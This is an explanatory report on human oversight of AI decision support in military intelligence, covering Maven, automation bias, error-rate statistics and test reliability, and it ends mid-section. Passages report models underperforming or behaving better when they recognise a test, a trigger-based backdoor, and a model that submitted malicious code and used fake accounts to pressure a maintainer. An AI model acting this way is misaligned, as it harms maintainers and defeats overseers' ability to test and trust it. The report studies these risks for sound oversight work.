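# Human oversight of trusted AI systems in national security analysis

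## How AI is used in national security analysis and what human oversight means

National security analysis turns raw information about foreign states and armed groups into judgments that political leaders and military commanders can act on. Intelligence agencies and military staffs have used computers for parts of this work for decades. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI), from software that finds objects in photographs to large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), which can answer questions about documents and draft new ones. Human oversight means that a person checks what this software produces and can stop any action that would follow from it.

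Much of this software is decision support: it analyses data and recommends a judgment or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Software that controls a weapon directly, such as the guidance that steers a missile in its final seconds, falls outside this class. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) made this distinction and listed what vendors and governments want decision support systems to do. Some tasks describe the present, such as mapping enemy forces or noticing odd ship movements. Others help with planning, such as matching a target with a weapon. The most ambitious are predictions, such as early warning that a state is preparing for war. Probasco and colleagues urged extra scrutiny for predictions about people, which they compared with weather forecasts. Weather forecasters have well-understood physics and long records of measurement but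 can still predict only a week or so ahead, and nobody has comparable laws or data for predicting what an enemy general will decide.

### One image on its way to a commander

Suppose a satellite photographs a patch of woodland where an enemy unit has hidden its vehicles. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through a similar case that shows where AI enters the analysis.

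The picture arrives with more images than people have time to look at, so image recognition software checks them first. The software, trained on labelled examples, marks shapes that resemble military vehicles. This is the oldest of the uses described here. In a 2017 test at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that studies satellite imagery, a team of people competed with software to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites in commercial images. According to the Stanford professor Amy Zegart, as reported in Fortune (2023), each side found 90% of the sites, so both missed one in ten. The software took 42 minutes, and the people took 80 times as long, or 56 hours.

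The next step is data fusion, which combines records from different sources about the same place or object. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the system combines the image of the concealed vehicles with intercepted communications between enemy commanders and social media posts from residents who have noticed unusual military movement. Each source is weak evidence alone, but they may be strong evidence together if they are about the same thing. That is harder to judge when a display shows the combined result as one symbol on a map.

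An analyst then has to work out what the combined picture means and write it down. Both steps now often involve a chatbot. The analyst can ask it a question in ordinary language (which unit is this, and where was it last week?), then have it turn the answer into a report in the usual format. The Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense now uses, offers its staff a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil. At launch, the department said the platform's answers would be grounded in web searches, meaning the software retrieves documents first and composes its answer from them. The department expects this to reduce "hallucinations", false statements that a language model produces fluently and confidently, but some may remain. Drafting with AI has also become ordinary office practice, and Pentagon officials have spoken openly of using it to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon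 officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

The report feeds into a briefing, which for a targeting staff may be a ranked list of targets. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, each entry gives a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians. A targeting analyst picks the woodland site and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. New intelligence then indicates that the vehicles are about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system offers one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. A commander, with a military lawyer available to advise, then weighs the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

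That is a real and difficult decision, but software generated the options, ranked the target, and selected and combined the evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mainly object that such systems narrow the choice before a person considers it.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known working example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies. It is named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first flagship AI programme. The system combines several steps of the path above by recognising objects in imagery, fusing data from many sources and supporting the selection of targets.

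The most frequently quoted figure about Maven concerns staffing. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people and matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this comparison and adds that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. The efficiency gain is impressive, but it also affects oversight. If 20 people produce what 2,000 once produced, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much output and has a hundredth of the time to spend on each item, unless the software saves that time elsewhere.

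The US military used Maven on a much larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages 342 targets a day, or about one every four minutes. Many staffs presumably shared the work, so no single reviewer had to handle every target. The total also doesn't show how many targets were correctly identified, which matters most for oversight.

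Use of Maven has spread quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a Pentagon contract of May 2024 was intended for thousands of users in five major commands. By January 2026 there were about 50,000 users, and by September more than 100,000. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed officials to make Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. In October, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that every Marine Corps command could use it. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, by Stanley's estimate in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). One shared system is easier to learn and maintain, but it leaves analysts with fewer separate tools whose results might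 disagree.

Other armed forces are also adopting AI, though Kahn and colleagues noted in May 2026 that most military decision support systems were still in development. Ukraine uses the Delta, GisArta and Kropyva systems to combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. Israel has used the Gospel and Lavender systems to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, amid much controversy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of public requests for proposals that China's armed forces issued in 2023 and 2024 for evidence of their plans for AI in command, intelligence and targeting.

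### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Faster military adoption of AI is official policy in the United States. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that the Department of War (2026) calls its AI Acceleration Strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects to lead the effort. One project develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give all three million of the department's military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models at every level of classification.

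Several of the orders directly affect the checking of AI systems. Staff must be able to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for future purchases. As a result, a model that an analyst has learned to trust may be replaced within weeks. The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It treats the speed of work and the rate of adoption as decisive measures of progress. Hegseth's stated rationale is that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what its operators intend.

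There is a serious argument for this, since an army that takes days to find a target its opponent can find in minutes will lose people and perhaps the war, and a check completed too late protects nobody. The department has also kept its older principles for responsible AI, which require that systems be traceable and reliable and that personnel exercise appropriate judgment over their use. The memorandum settles in advance which should usually give way when speed and checking conflict.

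GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users six months later, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The platform began with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in September 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Later that month, a senior official put the number of users in a single week above two million, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. These figures come from officials who are promoting the programme, and they include both clerks shortening emails and analysts asking about missile sites. Still, even if only a small share of those two million users are analysts, a lot of analysis is passing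 through chatbots.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

Oversight can mean several different jobs. An approver must consent before anything happens, which specialists call having a human in the loop. A supervisor, or human "on the loop", watches a system that can act without consent and steps in when it goes wrong. An auditor usually works at another time, checking a sample of past outputs or a log of mistakes to find out how often the system was right and why it failed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this kind of auditing for military units that use decision support systems, with regular certification of the unit and an officer who documents both the software's flaws and the users' errors, much as the services already do with accidents.

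Approval gets most of the public attention because it is the point at which a person visibly takes responsibility. But a person can approve an action with great care without examining the analysis behind it. In the woodland example, the commander may confirm that the rules of engagement permit a strike on enemy vehicles, that the munition suits the target and that the estimate of civilian harm is acceptable. If the shapes under the trees are in fact logging machinery, the plan will still pass these checks, because they all depend on the identification and none of them tests it. Someone would have to re-examine the image to find the error.

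Under US targeting procedure, staff review a target before a strike, but checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence is a separate, optional step called target vetting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, says that Central Command reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but that it is unclear whether anyone initiated vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The official may well be right, but the statement that a human reviewed the targets does not establish that anyone checked the evidence, because it would be true with or without vetting. There is also a gap in policy, since Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, does not cover decision support systems.

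### Misplaced trust and unintended escalation

Human checks on AI output can fail through what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, when other available evidence shows the system is wrong. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, an analyst misses a missile launcher that is clearly visible in a photograph because the software did not mark it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an analyst reports a launcher because the software marked one, although a second photograph shows a fuel lorry.

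Complacency means checking a system less than its possible errors warrant, usually because it has been reliable. An analyst who once opened every image behind an alert, but opens one in fifty after six months of reliable alerts, has probably become complacent, even if no error has yet slipped past. Checking a dependable system less often can be sensible, but it is hard to know how much less is warranted.

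The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice although it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment. Human judgment can therefore introduce errors as well as prevent them. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

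Errors of either kind matter most when they involve another armed state. Escalation is unintended when a conflict grows in a way that its leaders did not choose. It is accidental if it starts from a mistake or an unauthorised act. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an episode in spring 2026 that could have led to accidental escalation, when US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Escalation is inadvertent if a deliberate act crosses a line that the actor did not see. For instance, a state might bomb a radar to protect its own aircraft without knowing that its rival relies on the same radar for warning of a nuclear attack.

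Reliable AI systems are harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users soon find out that they cannot rely on a bad system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Each correct answer gives staff another sound reason to use the system, but it also makes checking the image themselves seem less necessary, so they watch a system with a good record less closely.

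## What a record of accuracy proves about the next case

Staff who check a reliable system less often are inferring that because it has been right so far, it will probably be right this time. That is true in most cases, but a national security staff cares a great deal about the exceptions, and even a system with a long record of accuracy may produce more of them than people tend to assume.

### A thousand correct calls

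Suppose a system has identified 1,000 vehicles in satellite images, and people on the ground have confirmed that every identification was correct. The system may still make mistakes. One that errs, on average, once in 2,000 cases would get 1,000 in a row right more often than not, and one that errs once in 500 would do so about one time in seven.

Statisticians use a clean record to estimate how high the error rate could plausibly be. Let p be the chance of an error on each case. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is implausible if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the highest plausible error rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate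 is about 3/n. After 1,000 correct calls, the bound is 0.3%, which would mean about 30 errors in the next 10,000.

After 1,000 confirmed cases without a mistake, thirty errors in the next 10,000 is an upper bound. A formula that goes back to Laplace in the 18th century gives a best estimate of about ten. It starts by treating every error rate as equally likely and, after n cases without a mistake, estimates the rate at 1/(n + 2). The true number may be zero. But a commander who wants assurance that the system errs less than once in 10,000 cases needs 30,000 confirmed cases without a mistake, and a single mistake in the record raises that requirement.

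No realistic record is long enough to show that the most serious failures are sufficiently rare. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this from experience alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly continuously for more than 340 years. Aviation regulators therefore also require flight-critical software to behave identically every time, and engineers work through possible failures in advance. A neural network learns its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so engineers have much less to inspect and must rely more on the record.

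The 3/n bound also depends on conditions that intelligence work often fails to meet. Someone must have checked the system's calls against what was actually there, and often nobody does. The cases must be independent, but 1,000 images of the same 20 bases are closer to 20 cases than to 1,000. The system must also be the same one that produced the record. Under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, the chatbot on an analyst's screen may have a familiar name but very little track record. Its predecessor's record is some evidence of how it will perform, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is without testing the new version.

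### When the target is rare

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular alert is true if the thing the system looks for is rare. Suppose software screens 10,000 ships for illicit missile parts, and five of the ships carry them. The software flags 99% of the ships that carry parts, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the ships that don't, which is its false alarm rate. On average the results look like this:

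| | Carrying parts | Not carrying parts | All ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4.95 | 99.95 | 104.9 |
| No alert | 0.05 | 9,895.05 | 9,895.1 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The software raises about 105 alerts, and about five of them are true, so its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 4.7%. An analyst who thinks "this software is 99% accurate, so this ship is 99% likely to be carrying missile parts" overestimates the probability by a factor of about 20.

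Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers. Write b for the base rate (how common the target is among all the cases), s for sensitivity and f for the false alarm rate. True alerts make up a share s × b of all cases, and false alerts make up f × (1 − b), so

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If 0.05% of ships are guilty (b = 0.0005) and the software flags 99% of guilty ships (s = 0.99) and 1% of innocent ones (f = 0.01), the share of alerts that are true is 0.000495 divided by 0.01049, or 0.047. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since the software already finds nearly every guilty ship. For half of the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

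The system in this example classifies 99% of all ships correctly, but software that never raised an alert would score 99.95% and find nothing. A claim of high accuracy therefore means little without the base rate and both error rates. The 90% that both sides scored in the 2017 missile-site test is a sensitivity (the share of real sites they found), which isn't enough to calculate how many of their alerts were false.

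Precision also changes with the setting. If a coast guard ran the same program only on ships that had recently called at a suspect port, and one in 20 of those carried parts, about 84% of its alerts would be true. An officer who had learned to trust the alerts there would trust them far too much on the open sea, where a smaller share of ships carry parts.

The table also shows where scarce analysts are most useful. Only about one in 200,000 ships without an alert carries parts, so there is little reason to search those ships again. Reviewing the flagged ships helps much more, even if the reviewer has the same error rates as the software. If the reviewer examines all 105 and makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, about six ships would remain under suspicion, and five of those would be carrying parts. Precision would rise from under 5% to over 80%, but this result depends heavily on the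 mistakes being unrelated.

### When conditions change

A record supports conclusions only about cases like those in it. Military systems collect most of their cases in peacetime, but staff need them most in a crisis, when ships may switch off their transponders and units that normally sit in barracks disperse into the countryside. If only ten of the 1,000 confirmed calls came from a crisis, then the record for crises is ten cases long. Ten correct calls out of ten are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

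Probasco and colleagues give some civilian examples. Models that had successfully predicted shopping trends, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where towns and fields look different. Operators cannot always see that performance has dropped. The policy group ARI similarly says that targeting software moved from one theatre of war to another will produce wrong outputs with full confidence, and that neither the operator nor the system can be relied on to detect the errors at the time.

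Like a change on the battlefield, a change in how a request is worded can make a model perform worse. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. The researchers deliberately made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and reworded the instructions without altering their meaning. Most models coped well with the technical faults, but many did noticeably worse with the reworded instructions. An analyst working under time pressure will probably not phrase a question the way the testers did.

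A crisis can also make a system more useful. If 50 of the 10,000 ships carried missile parts instead of five, a third of the alerts would be true instead of one in 21. But a crisis also makes more innocent behaviour look suspicious, such as merchant ships changing course to avoid the fighting, which raises the false alarm rate. Analysts can't tell from the peacetime record which effect will be larger.

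### An adversary who chooses the cases

Unlike a flood, an army hiding missiles has every reason to look for gaps in the software meant to detect them. This undermines the statistics more fundamentally than an unfamiliar landscape does. The error rate in a record is an average over the cases that happened to come up, but an intelligent opponent can pick the next case and will try to pick one that the system gets wrong.

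Suppose the software misses one vehicle in 300, nearly always because the vehicle is under a particular kind of netting. An enemy who learns this will cover its vehicles with that netting. The share of vehicles missed then rises from 0.3% to nearly 100%, although the software hasn't changed and its record was accurate.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways to cause such failures. An adversary could corrupt a model's training data so that it learns subtle errors, or feed it false sensor readings during an operation. Someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a specific trigger appears, which is the hardest case for anyone relying on a record. The model will pass every test that lacks the trigger, so its clean record would be no evidence against tampering. Researchers have produced these failures in experiments. There seem to be no publicly documented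 cases from real operations, though both the attacker and the victim would have reasons to keep one secret.

Concealment also distorts the record. Probasco and colleagues point out that adversaries try hardest to hide their most valuable capabilities, which are often rare, and that some adversaries are better at hiding them than others. A launcher that nobody found does not appear in the record as a miss. The cases that analysts could confirm are disproportionately the ones an enemy hid badly or didn't bother to hide, so the measured error rate will tend to be too low for the targets that matter most.

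Engineers can make models harder to fool, but according to CSET, existing techniques tend to reduce performance elsewhere and may fix one weakness while worsening another.

### When a check is worth its cost

None of this means that people should check everything. Analysts' time is scarce, and a check is worth making only if it can be expected to save more than it costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output goes through, and k the cost of checking it. Let c be the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer detects. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the errors that slip past the reviewer still cost p × (1 − c) × L, and the check itself costs k. The check pays for itself when

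p × L > p × (1 − c) × L + k, which simplifies to p × c × L > k.

Suppose a maritime intelligence unit receives 10,000 outputs from a system that errs once in 1,000 cases. A check costs $100 of an analyst's time and catches half of the errors. For 9,900 of the outputs, an error means some muddled paperwork that costs $2,000 to put right. The other 100 could lead a navy to board a foreign ship, and an error there would cost $10 million. Checking a routine output saves an expected $1 (0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000), so it is a waste of $99. Checking a serious one saves an expected $5,000. The totals for the whole batch are:

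| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $1,019,800 | $1,019,800 |
| Check everything | $1,000,000 | $509,900 | $1,509,900 |
| Check the 100 serious outputs | $10,000 | $519,800 | $529,800 |

Checking everything is worse than checking nothing. The sensible policy is to check only the 1% of outputs that account for about 98% of the expected loss. The system's average error rate doesn't show how concentrated the loss is, because it counts a muddled cargo record and a wrongly boarded ship as one error each. Rabanser and colleagues similarly object to average success rates for AI agents because they treat a harmless formatting slip and a deleted file alike. They keep their safety score out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe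 the other 1%.

By the same rule, a check is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than k / (p × c), which is $200,000 with these figures. Nobody can put an exact price on a wrongful strike or a clash between two navies, but a staff can still know that a naval clash would cost more than that.

After a clean record, a cautious staff would set p at 3/n rather than zero, because with p at zero the rule would never recommend a check. The catch rate tends to fall as a system proves reliable, because reviewers become less vigilant. The value of k has to include the harm that checks do through delay and through wrongly rejecting correct outputs. If the reviewer in this example wrongly rejected 1% of the correct outputs, the unit would throw out about 20 good outputs for every error it caught. That may be tolerable if rejecting an output means asking for another photograph, but much less so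 if it means letting a missile launcher drive away.

Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong would take even less work, if the system could identify them. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after every task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closer to their overall success rate. But on one of the two sets of tasks, a test of general research skills, they were no better than older models at rating their failures lower than their successes, and some of the newest were worse. So staff who check only the low-confidence outputs may still miss many errors.

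### Test scores and consistency

A new system has no operational record, so buyers go by its test scores. The usual score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how much this score leaves out. They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They added three close variants of each question and asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times.

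On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. On this consistency measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the gaps between models were wider. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Carbon by about two percentage points on single tries but by 12 on consistency (92.4% against 80.5%).

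Some decline is inevitable, because 16 answers offer more chances to fail than one. If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. An analyst can often expose an unstable answer by asking again, but if the model makes the same mistake each time, the repeated answer will look like confirmation.

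Errors in visual perception, a skill that matters for intelligence analysis, also accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects, and partly hidden objects repeatedly caused trouble. Letting a model reason for longer helped little with vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only three on vision tasks.

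The 14% failure rate can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier models had got wrong and used mostly AI-generated pictures. They also tested general-purpose models, not the specialised detectors that search satellite images. But the gap between being right once and being right every time also appears outside this exam. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent task five times and found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases.

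### Models that recognise a test

A test score can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can happen. A model may underperform on purpose to seem less capable, or it may present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is in use.

Models can often tell a test from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three main American developers did best within its family. The study measured only this ability, and a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it.

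The models did well when asked outright, and models also seem to recognize tests when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a Claude model's internal activity that showed signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a standard coding test and in under 1% of real conversations. Reading what a model writes is not a dependable way to detect this recognition. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found an internal signal separating tests from ordinary use in all six models they examined, but at least 94% of each model's responses contained no hint of it.

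The best evidence that an obvious test can change a model's behaviour comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which investigates how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence that told the models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the bias, so a buyer who measured it in an obvious test would underestimate it.

It can be very hard to tell what a good test result means. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that during one of its cybersecurity tests in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because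 the models realised they were being tested. If the developer and a specialist government institute can't agree on this, a military purchasing office is unlikely to be able to settle it.

This problem concerns chatbots and agents. A program that only draws boxes around ships has no evident way to represent that someone is testing it, so this problem probably doesn't affect its test results, though the other doubts still apply.

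### Human analysts have the same weaknesses

A defender of lighter checks can fairly reply that people are no more reliable, and question why a fallible analyst should oversee a system with a better record.

Evidence supports the reply on accuracy. Kelly and colleagues also gave their original questions to people, who worked without tools or a time limit. Individuals got 90.8% right, well below the best models. The comparison favoured the people, since the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve, while keeping questions that earlier models had got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also describes an experiment in which people retried, later in the same session, reasoning questions they had missed. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent. None of these people were intelligence analysts on the job, and public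 figures on analysts' error rates are scarce, but there is no obvious reason to expect analysts to be exempt.

Much of the case for checking AI systems applies equally to people. The 3/n bound is calculated the same way for a person, and it is usually higher because few analysts have made 1,000 major judgments that anyone has confirmed. If a customs officer has a 1% false alarm rate, most of that officer's alerts about rare smugglers will be false too. The cost rule also applies whoever or whatever produced the output. Agencies that have colleagues review an analyst's report before it goes to a minister already apply it, at least roughly.

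Changed conditions affect both people and AI systems, but somewhat differently. The crew of the USS Vincennes showed how badly people can judge under stress, but a person can sometimes recognise that a situation is new and slow down. Probasco and colleagues argue that where observations are scarce, traditional analysis is more valuable than AI because it can draw on a richer understanding of the context. Deception also works on people. In 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German intelligence that the main invasion would come at Calais. But a blind spot in shared software such as Maven can mislead more people at once because it affects every user, while a trick that fools one analyst may not fool the next.

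People also behave better when an inspector is in the room, but recognising a test is a bigger problem with AI because test results make up so much of what anyone knows about a new model. Colleagues have seen an analyst with 15 years' experience work on many ordinary days, which they can't have done with a model that arrived last month.

The reply is a good argument against singling out AI, but a weaker one for dropping the check, because a reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the system. The reviewer has to catch enough of the system's errors to justify the review, and that depends largely on whether the two make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that they do. People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and logic, while the models showed the reverse pattern. This suggests that human review is more likely to help with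 image identifications than with calculations.

Reviewers can't rely on their own sense of which cases are difficult to predict where a model will fail. Questions that all four people had solved were no easier for the models than questions that one of the four had missed (89% correct against 93%). An analyst who approves the images that look easy and studies only the hard ones may miss some of the model's errors.

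### When a record justifies lighter checks

A record of accuracy sometimes justifies less checking. Suppose software has translated 50,000 routine notices from foreign ports, and bilingual staff have confirmed the results. The software version hasn't changed, the next notice will look much like the last, and nobody gains much by fooling the software. The upper bound on its error rate is tiny, and a mistake would waste only an hour of someone's time, so reading every translation would be a poor use of a linguist. The staff should still check a sample, mostly to find out if something has changed.

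A system that identifies missile launchers during a crisis may have an equally impressive record, but few of its correct calls came from a crisis, an enemy is trying to deceive it, and an error could kill people. Its record is a good reason to use it and to look first where it points, but not to act on an alert that nobody has examined. Most uses fall between these two cases. CSET advises applying AI to narrow questions that suit it and leaving problems such as interpreting an adversary's intent to people. This advice fits the statistics, since narrow questions come up often and usually have answers that someone can confirm, whereas a staff may have to judge whether a rival is about to attack only a few times in a generation.

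Permission to check less should also end when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set criteria for continuing to use a system and make every deployment reversible, much as they already adjust the rules of engagement. A unit that normally samples one port notice in 50 could go back to reading all of them when a new model arrives, or when the ships in those notices become important to a navy.

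## Why people check a reliable system less

A unit can decide to check a system less because its long record justifies it. Often, though, checking declines without anyone deciding that it should. The written procedure stays the same and reviewers still approve every output, but they look less closely than they used to. They then catch a smaller share of errors, which can cancel most of the benefit of better software.

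### How many errors get through

An error reaches the reader of a report only if the software makes it and the reviewer misses it, so

errors that pass = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose a unit reviews 10,000 machine-drafted reports a year. Its old software gets 5% of them wrong, and the reviewers, who have learned to expect mistakes, catch 80% of the errors. The unit then buys software that gets only 1% wrong, and the reviewers relax and catch 20%. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the new software had been slightly less accurate.

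| Software | Wrong reports | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 5% error rate | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 (1%) |
| New, 1% error rate | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 (0.8%) |
| New, 2% error rate | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 (1.6%) |

The new software makes a fifth as many errors as the old, but the number that reach readers has fallen by only a fifth, because reviewers now catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. Reviewers miss four times the share of errors they used to, so the software has to make less than a quarter as many errors before fewer reach readers. If the new software had a 2% error rate, 60% more errors would reach readers than with the old software.

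The catch rates in this example are invented, and there seem to be no public figures for intelligence reviewers. The example also leaves out the time reviewers save by checking less. A unit that lets through 80 errors instead of 100 with much less work is better off, and it could spend the saved hours on the few reports where an error would be serious. But it could also use them to produce more reports. If it issued 50,000 a year with the better software, 400 wrong ones would get through.

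### Attention moves to other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at noticing failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine alternated.

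When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they were able to see the failures, but when they had other tasks, they moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it. This is usually sensible, because a fuel tank will run dry if nobody manages it, while an automated monitor will mostly work without being watched.

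In the experiment, steady performance seems to have dulled people's attention whatever its quality. Some of the constant routines were poor, so the result doesn't quite show that people stop checking good systems. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite on consistently accurate software, is more relevant, but it compared that software with software of varying accuracy, so it doesn't separate the effects of quality and steadiness either. The difference may not matter much to an analyst, since a system with a good record is usually steady as well.

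Giving reviewers only one task may help less than the 1993 result suggests. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias among people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical images or interpreting heart traces. One possible reason is that a faint tumour, unlike a failed gauge, is easy to miss even when someone looks at it. Details in satellite images are probably easy to miss in the same way.

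Attention also lapses outside the laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email by Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. It drove so smoothly that he missed motorway exits while "immersed in emails or calls". The paper also cites research in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other, possibly less capable, systems. If analysts do the same, they may trust a new chatbot because they trusted its predecessor.

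This shift of attention is partly the purpose of the software. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that militaries want AI to take over mental work so that people can concentrate on larger decisions. A staff of 20 that does the work of 2,000 can't check most of it. But the same habit of not checking also affects the outputs that someone was supposed to examine.

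### Rare errors are harder to spot

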